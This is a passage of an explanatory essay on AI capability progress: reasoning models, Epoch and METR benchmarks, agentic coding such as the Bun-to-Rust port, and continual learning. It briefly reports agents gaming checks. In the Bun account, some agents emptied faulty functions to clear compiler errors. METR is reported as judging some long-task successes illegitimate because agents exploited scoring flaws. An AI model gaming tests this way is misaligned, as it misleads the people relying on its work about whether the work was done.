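|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 759 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 87.2% | 88.5% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
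| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 38.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

V3 and R1 are the most useful models to compare because both come from the same pretrained model, though the comparison may understate the effect of reasoning training, since DeepSeek had also used an early reasoning model to help train V3. R1 did far better in mathematics and programming contests, but only about seven points better at fixing real software and five points better on factual questions. Thinking for longer doesn't help much with a fact the model never learned. DeepSeek attributed the small gain in software to having done little reinforcement learning there, because each attempt takes a long time to check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored slightly higher than both o1 and R1 on SWE-bench Verified.

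OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* says o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME and beat people with PhDs on GPQA. It also says o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. These improvements may have mattered more than the scores, because they gave laboratories two new things to scale.

### Knowing when to think longer

Of the items on Russell's list, these models came closest to supplying the ability to manage mental activity. AlphaGo's computations were all of one kind, but a reasoning model thinks in text, so it can use any kind of step that people can write down. It can split a problem into cases, try a small example, check a result or abandon an approach. Rewarding right answers teaches it which of these to do next, so no one has to work out a formula for the value of each thought.

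R1-Zero did more of this as training went on. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" in its reasoning and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared in the first 4,000 steps, appeared occasionally up to step 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The researchers call one example an "aha moment", in which the model stops in the middle of an algebra problem and goes back over its work. But "wait" became common at about the time DeepSeek raised the length limit, which may be part of the reason, and a model can write the word without finding a mistake.

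R1 also learned to write less for easy problems and more for hard ones, but it still overthinks some simple questions because its training rewarded right answers without penalising length. Suppose that a right answer earns a reward of 1, and that a 500-token answer is right 90% of the time and a 5,000-token answer 91% of the time. The long answer then gets the higher average reward. If the reward were reduced by 0.01 for every thousand tokens, the short answer would average 0.895 and the long one 0.86. Someone has to choose the size of such a penalty to make the trade-off Russell described between a better result and the time spent thinking.

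People still have much control over how much a model thinks. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists 2025 models under names such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)". The words in brackets show how much thinking the tester allowed.

By early 2025 machines had a large part of this ability, at least for problems whose answers a program can check. They put more work into harder problems, changed approach when stuck and caught some of their own errors, but they were poor at stopping at the right point. Russell had also meant deciding what to think about in the real world, where there are billions of possible steps. A mathematics problem that takes a few minutes doesn't test that.

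### How far ahead of the trend?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record from 20 June 2024. According to Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026, o1-preview reached 135.8 on 12 September 2024, and o1 reached 142.7 on 17 December. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the earlier pace at about eight points a year. With AI Impacts' formula, o1-preview was

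$$\frac{135.8 - 130.0}{8} - 0.23 \approx 0.5 \text{ years}$$

ahead of the trend, and o1 was

$$\frac{142.7 - 130.0}{8} - 0.49 \approx 1.1 \text{ years}$$

ahead. Strictly speaking, o1-preview never held the record, because OpenAI released the smaller o1-mini on the same day and it scored 136.6. That makes the September lead about seven months.

These results depend heavily on the earlier pace, which is uncertain. The figure of eight points a year uses estimates from before 2023, which Epoch AI warns are unreliable. Epoch AI's later analysis found a pace of six points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 onwards.

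| Assumed pace before reasoning models | o1-mini's lead, September 2024 | o1's lead, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 10 months | 19 months |
| 8 points a year | 7 months | 13 months |
| 15 points a year | 3 months | 4 months |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figure for the time since April 2024. That figure would be the right baseline only if progress had already sped up before the first reasoning models came out.

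The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% range for o1-mini is 133.0 to 138.0. At eight points a year, that is a lead of two to nine months. The range for o1 is narrower and implies a lead of ten to fifteen months. Epoch AI also fitted a line to the scores of non-reasoning models and gave a range for where the next record should fall. In September 2024 the top of that range was about 137.7, so o1-mini was still inside it. By December the top was 139.2, and o1 was clearly above it.

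Models without reasoning training took five and a half months to catch up with o1-mini. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last big model of this kind, passed it in February 2025 with a score of 137.6. No non-reasoning model in Epoch AI's comparison reached o1's score. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1, and R1, which added reasoning training to the same pretrained model, scored 139.7. That gain was as large as ten months of progress at the old pace. R1 did not set a record, because o1 had already scored higher.

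Reasoning training was therefore probably worth between 6 and 18 months of progress at the earlier pace. That is more than GPT-4's lead of five to six months on MMLU, and a big advance even for a fast-moving field, but far less than the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

Training models to reason raised capabilities immediately, but it mattered mostly because it made later progress faster. On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3, which was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. The reasoning line then rose by 14 points a year, compared with six for the older line. If the older line had continued to June 2026, the gap would have been about 19 points, and only a quarter of it would have come from the initial jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise finds a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as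 steep on three of its four measures.

It is less certain that the idea caused all of this. Over the same few months, laboratories also started using more computing power to run their models and doing more reinforcement learning in general. One of Epoch AI's earlier analyses dates the speed-up to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong, likewise finds that several models without built-in reasoning already lie on the faster trend in time horizons, the length of task that models can complete.

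The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests, since the three measures that show it draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and it shows no speed-up. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a real one.

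*General capability*, another online post, objects that the spacing of the index's points, like that of IQ points, comes from the statistical model behind it, so twice as many points a year needn't mean twice as much progress. This is a good objection to the claim about rates, but it weakens the claim that o1 was ahead much less, because the time GPT-4.5 took to pass o1-mini depends on which model scored higher, not on how far apart their scores are.

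The faster pace might also be temporary. *METR time horizons* argues that progress will probably slow down in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and can no longer grow as quickly. But up to June 2026, the records on the index still followed a straight line.

Training models to reason didn't give OpenAI a lasting lead. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, o1 stayed at the top of the index for just over three months. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview and published the method. This fits Hanson's view that competitors stay close together when information leaks, though here OpenAI may have shown others what to try simply by releasing a working model.

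### A half-century jump on one test

Progress over the same period looks far more sudden on ARC-AGI-1, a test François Chollet designed in 2019 to measure how well a system picks up new rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, found that o1 did only modestly well and asked why its scores in mathematics were so much better.

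In December 2024, three months after o1-preview, OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Scores had risen from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, a little over one point a year. o3's lower score was more than fifty years ahead of that trend. This is a substantial jump by AI Impacts' definition, whereas o1 was about a year ahead of the trend on the Epoch index.

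Much of the difference comes from the test. An answer counts only if every square is right, so models could improve for years and still score near zero, and a nearly flat trend makes any later rise look enormous. OpenAI's o1 also fell in between, at around 30%. OpenAI had trained that early o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, and the version it released in April 2025 scored only about 53%. The improvement was real and rapid, but the "fifty years" figure mostly reflects how poorly the test recorded progress before 2024.

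ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, has a more complete record of scores. The released version of o3 scored about 3%. Grok 4 reached 16% in July 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro 54% in December and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77% in February 2026, and the best scores later passed 90%. Scores rose very fast, but over many releases from several companies. All the models named here were reasoning models, so the improvement looks more like the rapid development of a known method than the arrival of another missing idea.

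### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or draws out ones it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. With one attempt, the reasoning models did better than the base models they were trained from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

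To see how this can happen, suppose that a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and that after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, but the trained model averages only 50%, because it is almost certain to solve the first and never solves the second.

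Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during a training run. The share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. They also found that the base model was quite likely to produce the trained model's answers itself. Training on solutions written by a stronger model let a model solve problems that its base couldn't, so the limit seems to come from a model learning only from its own attempts.

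Some of the right answers could have been lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind a sample of right answers to very hard problems. On one set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in the programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing.

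So the result is probably right for the models they tested, but most of these were small and had fairly short training. Researchers at NVIDIA reported in May 2025 that a small model did learn to solve some problems its base never solved, after much longer training on more varied tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues, claiming that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems that usually runs from easier to harder, can take a model beyond its base's abilities. This could plausibly work because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, but after it has mastered easier ones, it may begin to succeed occasionally, and the training can then build on those successes.

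The distinction also matters less in practice than it sounds. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, and a model that is right once in 128 attempts is useless to someone who can't tell which answer is right. Training the model to answer reliably is a real gain, even if the base model could in some sense already solve the problem.

It matters more for what happens next. If this training mostly draws out abilities that models gained in pretraining, the idea could produce one quick gain, and further gains would need better pretrained models or a way to discover things they don't contain. Guo and colleagues partly agree. They think pretrained models already have great potential for reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock. Yue and colleagues think models may need better ways to explore, or training in which they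 act over many turns and see the results, instead of writing one long answer and finding out whether it was right.

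## 2025 to 2026: planning and doing long tasks

A competition problem takes a few minutes, but a project can take weeks. Russell thought machines could already plan long projects if somebody gave them the high-level actions, such as "write the chapter", but couldn't discover such actions themselves.

### Earlier attempts

In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave reinforcement learning a standard way to represent high-level actions, which they called options. An option specifies where it can start, what to do while it runs and when to stop. For example, the option "go to the door" can start anywhere in a room, moves the robot towards the door, and stops when the robot gets there. With this option, a robot crossing six rooms, at ten steps per room, makes six choices instead of sixty.

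Options worked well when researchers wrote them by hand, but learning them was harder. In 2016 Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup published a method that adjusted the options during training to earn more reward. The options tended to shrink to a single step, or one of them grew to cover the whole task. Training for reward didn't prevent this, because sixty good single steps earn as much as six good options.

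In 2018 Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues removed the task altogether. They rewarded simulated robots for behaving in ways that a second network could distinguish, and some of the robots learned to run or do flips. This is close to what Russell wanted, but a network can also distinguish two ways of lying on the floor, so the actions this method finds are distinct but not necessarily useful.

### How an agent divides up its work

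The systems that now do long tasks mostly avoid this problem. A language-model agent is a language model inside a program, often called a harness, that lets it act. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model uses the result to write its next step. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the budget runs out.

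An agent also writes its plan as text. If asked to add a payment page to a website, it might write a to-do list with five items, split the first into smaller ones, and cross them off as it goes. It could learn to plan this way from its pretraining text, which was full of manuals, project plans and programmers' records of what they changed. Reinforcement learning on tasks with tools then strengthens the ways of dividing up work that succeed.

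A model can only take in a limited amount of text at a time, so on long tasks agents save their plans and findings in files and read them again later. They also give parts of the task to other agents. If a job has 40 parts that each require reading 20,000 tokens, an agent working alone would have to read 800,000 tokens. If other agents do the parts and each reports back in 300 tokens, the first agent has to read only 12,000.

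Agents can also store procedures that work. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, which used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. It wrote a short program for each new skill, tested it in the game, and saved it if it worked. Later programs could call earlier ones, and Voyager could reuse the saved programs in a new Minecraft world.

None of this helps much if the agent can't recover from mistakes. If a task has 100 steps and each goes right 99% of the time, the agent completes the whole task 37% of the time. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, it succeeds 90% of the time. METR found early on, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than with single steps.

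### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it over 22 million times a month. It was 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves the programmer to free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate the whole program into Rust, a process he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

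Sumner made the two biggest decisions himself. The agents would translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and the Rust code would follow the old code as closely as possible. He then spent about three hours talking to Claude about how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Agents also went through every data structure in the program, worked out how long each part had to stay in memory, and listed the answers in a second file. All later agents used these two files as shared notes.

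Sumner next ran a trial on three files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong. Sumner then started the same procedure on all 1,448 files. Within about two minutes the agents were undoing each other's work, because they shared one copy of the code and some were running commands that reset it. He had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands and divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

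At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. Compiling the code produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a work queue. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, but they had stopped a few hours after Sumner added a rule for the reviewers. Once the code compiled, the agents turned to the failing tests, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

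All the tests passed on the eleventh day. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program would have needed about a year. The new version fixed 128 old faults but introduced 19 known new ones, all since fixed. Willison (2026) checked the copy of Anthropic's programming agent on his computer and found signs that it was already running on the new version.

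The agents carried out a very large project and divided much of it up sensibly, but Sumner chose the main stages, watched them for most of the eleven days, and stepped in when the plan failed. The job also suited agents unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, a million automatic checks could detect mistakes, and the average file had only 370 lines. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and by that standard much of the port was a large number of short tasks. The exceptions were problems that involved the whole program, such as circular dependencies between its parts.

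### How METR measures long tasks

METR introduced its time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled programmers to do a set of tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. An agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

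$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent usually works several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

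The first four rows below come from METR's (2026) January table. The others come from a later version of its data, reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Between the two versions, METR corrected an error that had made some recent horizons too long, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
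| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
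| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 3.1 hours |

The 80% horizons are about four to ten times shorter than the 50% ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two figures imply a $k$ of about 0.6. If the curve still held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them.

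The longest horizons are the least certain. METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks are that long. In January, it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. It also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, for example because the agent had exploited a flaw in the scoring. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, METR gives three horizons but endorses none of them: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and over 270 hours if they count as successes.

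In November 2026, METR published new results on a set of longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

### A steeper line or a jump?

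The 50% horizon has been growing faster. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every 196 days, which makes it 3.6 times as long each year. METR's later fit for models since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months would mean tenfold growth a year.

Single models have rarely been far above the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 doubled GPT-5.2's record two months after GPT-5.2 came out. A doubling normally took a little over four months, so Opus 4.6 was about two months ahead. Mythos Preview was almost exactly on the trend by METR's central estimate of 17.4 hours, but at 80% success it doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's record in two months, which put it about two months ahead. The uncertainty intervals for these estimates are much wider than the leads. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers three and a half doublings, or about fifteen months of progress.

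Some of the apparent speed-up may come from the tasks themselves. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that for AI, tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier than tasks that take them 30. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the speed-up seemed to begin. But this can't explain the progress since then, because from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview the horizon doubled about four times in fourteen months, all above that range.

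The pace is also better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times are all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3.

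Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a jump. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's own capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could show a single step at Mythos with no other change in pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right. Both readings include a lasting increase in pace, and neither explains it by a single new idea about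 planning.

In its original paper, METR attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. One would expect these improvements to matter from the 100-step example, and developers can make them gradually.

### Real work is messier

METR's original tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and are mostly in software, machine learning or computer security. METR found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, but expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

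Inside AI companies, agents do much worse than METR's benchmark suggests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate that their agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 33 and 41 times longer. This is partly because METR's programmers were new to each task, and a company's own staff would finish it faster. Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference, which would still leave a factor of three or four. Staff may also give agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

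The same companies still report fast improvement. OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 29% at building environments for training or testing models.

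In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, a task that requires judgement, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is close to the difficulty Russell had in mind with his robot that doesn't know standing up is worthwhile. The models had to see which evaluations would be worth having, which is a different skill from carrying one out.

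### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests whether a system can work out how to play small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The system has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

The best model scored 0.5% at the release in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, a gain of about 7.5 points a month. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, gaining another 32.5 points in six weeks, which put it about three months ahead of that pace. The earlier rise to 30% is harder to judge because there was no previous trend to compare it with.

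The scoring also makes progress look more abrupt. Under the rules at release, ARC Prize divided the number of actions a person needed by the number a system took, and squared the result. A system that took ten times as many actions as a person got 1% for that level, and one that took twice as many got 25%. A model could therefore become far better at exploring before its score rose much above zero. These results look like very fast progress over six months, perhaps including a jump of a few months.

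On the day that Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a different harness. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed for managing the text that the model has in view as a game goes on. Since the same model got both scores on the same day, the extra 37 points came from better software around the model, not from progress over time. This suggests that Astra could already explore these games well but had trouble keeping track of what it had found. It's unclear whether the same features would help as much outside such games, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that the result makes Astra an AGI.

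### Do machines discover their own actions?

Agents can now divide up and carry out long software projects when automatic checks catch their mistakes and a person is watching. They are less dependable when the result is hard to check.

Russell's harder test was whether a system could find useful actions by itself and reuse them for new goals. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence on the first part, since nobody tells the model what its actions do. Voyager, which used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, built a library of actions and reused them. But GPT-4's training text already included a lot about Minecraft, and the researchers had supplied the basic commands. Neither shows a machine building its own repertoire over months, which would also need lasting learning from experience.

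The source of a system's actions is easiest to see in robotics. In Google's SayCan system from 2022, a language model chose the next step from a fixed list of skills that engineers had trained, such as picking up a sponge. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed π0.5, a robot system that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. It chose each subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then worked out the movements. It was planning at more than one level in the physical world, but people had labelled subtasks like these in its training data.

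There are real cases of discovery too. In 2019, the year of Russell's book, OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for hiding or finding. Over hundreds of millions of games, they learned to build shelters, to use ramps to climb over walls, and eventually to stand on a box and ride it across the arena, which the researchers hadn't expected. What they learned was useful only in that small simulated world.

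Machines therefore have most of the planning ability Russell described, but only the beginnings of the ability to discover high-level actions, which he thought such planning required. A model trained on text learns its high-level actions from language and culture, as people mostly do. These were enough for models to do much longer tasks than he thought possible without a breakthrough. Training on text helps far less with actions that no person has ever thought of.

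## 2025 to 2026: learning that accumulates

An agent that discovers something useful also has to remember it, and a language model can't do that by itself. Its developer trains it, stops adjusting its parameters (weights) and releases it. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains that nothing the model reads or does after that changes the weights. If it spends a day learning a company's software, it starts the next conversation without that knowledge unless somebody has saved what it learned or trained the model on it.

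This is the main reason people so often say cumulative learning is the item on Russell's list that is still missing. Each new model is better than the last at language, planning and deciding how long to think, but nearly all of them, like GPT-1, have weights that stay fixed after release. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, researchers increasingly see this as one of the largest gaps between people and AI.

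Continual learning is lasting learning from new experience after people have started using a system. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes it as an update:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $s$ is everything the system keeps outside them (such as notes), $e$ is the new experience, and $U$ is the procedure that learns from it. Most products today update $s$ but not $\theta$.

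### Catastrophic forgetting

If a developer keeps training a model on whatever it encounters, the new training can overwrite what the model already knows. Researchers demonstrated this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in neural networks in 1989.

A simple example is a network that multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Its first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and training settles on weights of 1 and 1. Its second task is to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only the first weight affects this output, so training raises it to 3, and the network now outputs 4 on the first task. Weights of 3 and −1 would have got both tasks right, but the second round of training did not penalise mistakes on the first task.

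The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Retraining the tiny network on the first task and then the second cuts its error on the first from 2 to 1, and another round cuts it to 0.5. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* reports a consensus that small networks practically need replay in the harder versions of the problem. But with a language model, replay means processing old text at every update, and a company that builds on another company's model usually doesn't have that text. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or leave the old weights unchanged and add new ones.

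Large pretrained models make the problem easier in some ways, because pretraining already covers so much that a new task may need only a small change. Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of options, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His proposed cure draws on continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units of a network to random values. But his group published that method to solve a different problem, that of networks that can no longer learn anything new after long training. He has not yet shown that it stops large language models from forgetting.

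### Notes and long contexts

The simplest substitute is to keep the experience in the context window, the text a model can take in at once. A model that has just seen ten corrected paragraphs will usually write a better eleventh, with no change to its weights.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. In one of its six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table and column names are obscure, and some tables give prices in cents while others use dollars. The model can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more if it makes fewer, so it should do better as it learns how the database works. Halfway through, the database changes, which makes some of what the model has learned wrong.

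The researchers ran each system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every question, and calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with history} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 52 with it has gained 12 of the 60 available points, or 20%. This is close to the test for Russell's item, which compares an experienced system with a fresh copy, although these tasks are much shorter than months of work.

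Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the best gain, 25.4%, with its whole history left in the context window. When it kept a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. A more elaborate memory system called ACE gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Models often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. These systems learned from experience, but they missed about three quarters of the possible improvement, and the software designed to help them remember mostly reduced their gains.

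When an agent's context window fills up, the agent has to summarise what is in it and guess which details will matter later. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, noticed that the programming agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary had left out the reason for it.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents that can keep notes and reusable procedures but can't change their weights. Its 120 tasks are based on real jobs. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level before trying the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

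Those figures are weak evidence of how much it learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a fixed 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of levels and finish about 24% of tasks. The later levels may be harder, so an agent could learn something and still have a steady pass rate. Asawa and colleagues' comparison with a fresh start is more informative, although their best result came from an older model.

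### Training again and again

A developer can also periodically train a model on data collected from its use. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory sells a similar service to other companies. A customer picks an open model and connects it to the customer's own software, and the platform retrains the model on feedback about its work.

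Retraining can teach new facts as well as better habits. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented elections, disasters and sports results for 2030 to 2035, so that no model could have read about them. In their method, Synapse, one language model turns these events into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, and another model trains on them. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 then answered 79.1% of questions correctly, compared with 53.7% with an alternative method. It did especially well on questions that connect several events, but worse on exact numbers, such as the wind speed in an imaginary hurricane, for which looking up the answer still worked better.

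In 2025 researchers at MIT had models write their own training notes. According to Mint, a model with one billion parameters went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving over 70%. But the researchers found that each new update made the model somewhat worse at what it had learned from earlier ones.

Training a small set of added weights reduces the damage. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. A method called LoRA leaves these unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to them. If each matrix is eight numbers wide, the two have 65,536 weights in total, or 0.4% as many as the layer. A developer can remove this addition, called an adapter, if it turns out badly. Training an adapter usually takes many steps, but in February 2026 the company Sakana AI described a network that reads a document and immediately produces an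 adapter for it.

All these methods depend on knowing which experiences are worth learning from. A program that passes its tests gives a clear signal, but a customer who stops replying might be satisfied or might have given up. Companies also test a model's safety before releasing it, and the results apply less well to a model that has kept changing since.

### Networks that learn as they read

Other researchers want the network to change itself during use, which is called test-time training. Google's Titans, a design by Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni, adds a memory that is itself a small neural network. As the model reads, it turns each piece of text into a cue $k_t$ and the content $v_t$ that the memory should recall when it gets that cue. Leaving out one term, the memory $M$ changes like this:

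$$M_t = (1-\alpha)\,M_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The last part is an ordinary training step, with $\eta$ setting its size. It changes the memory most when the text is surprising, meaning the memory's prediction was far off. The factor $1-\alpha$ makes old contents fade so that the memory doesn't fill up.

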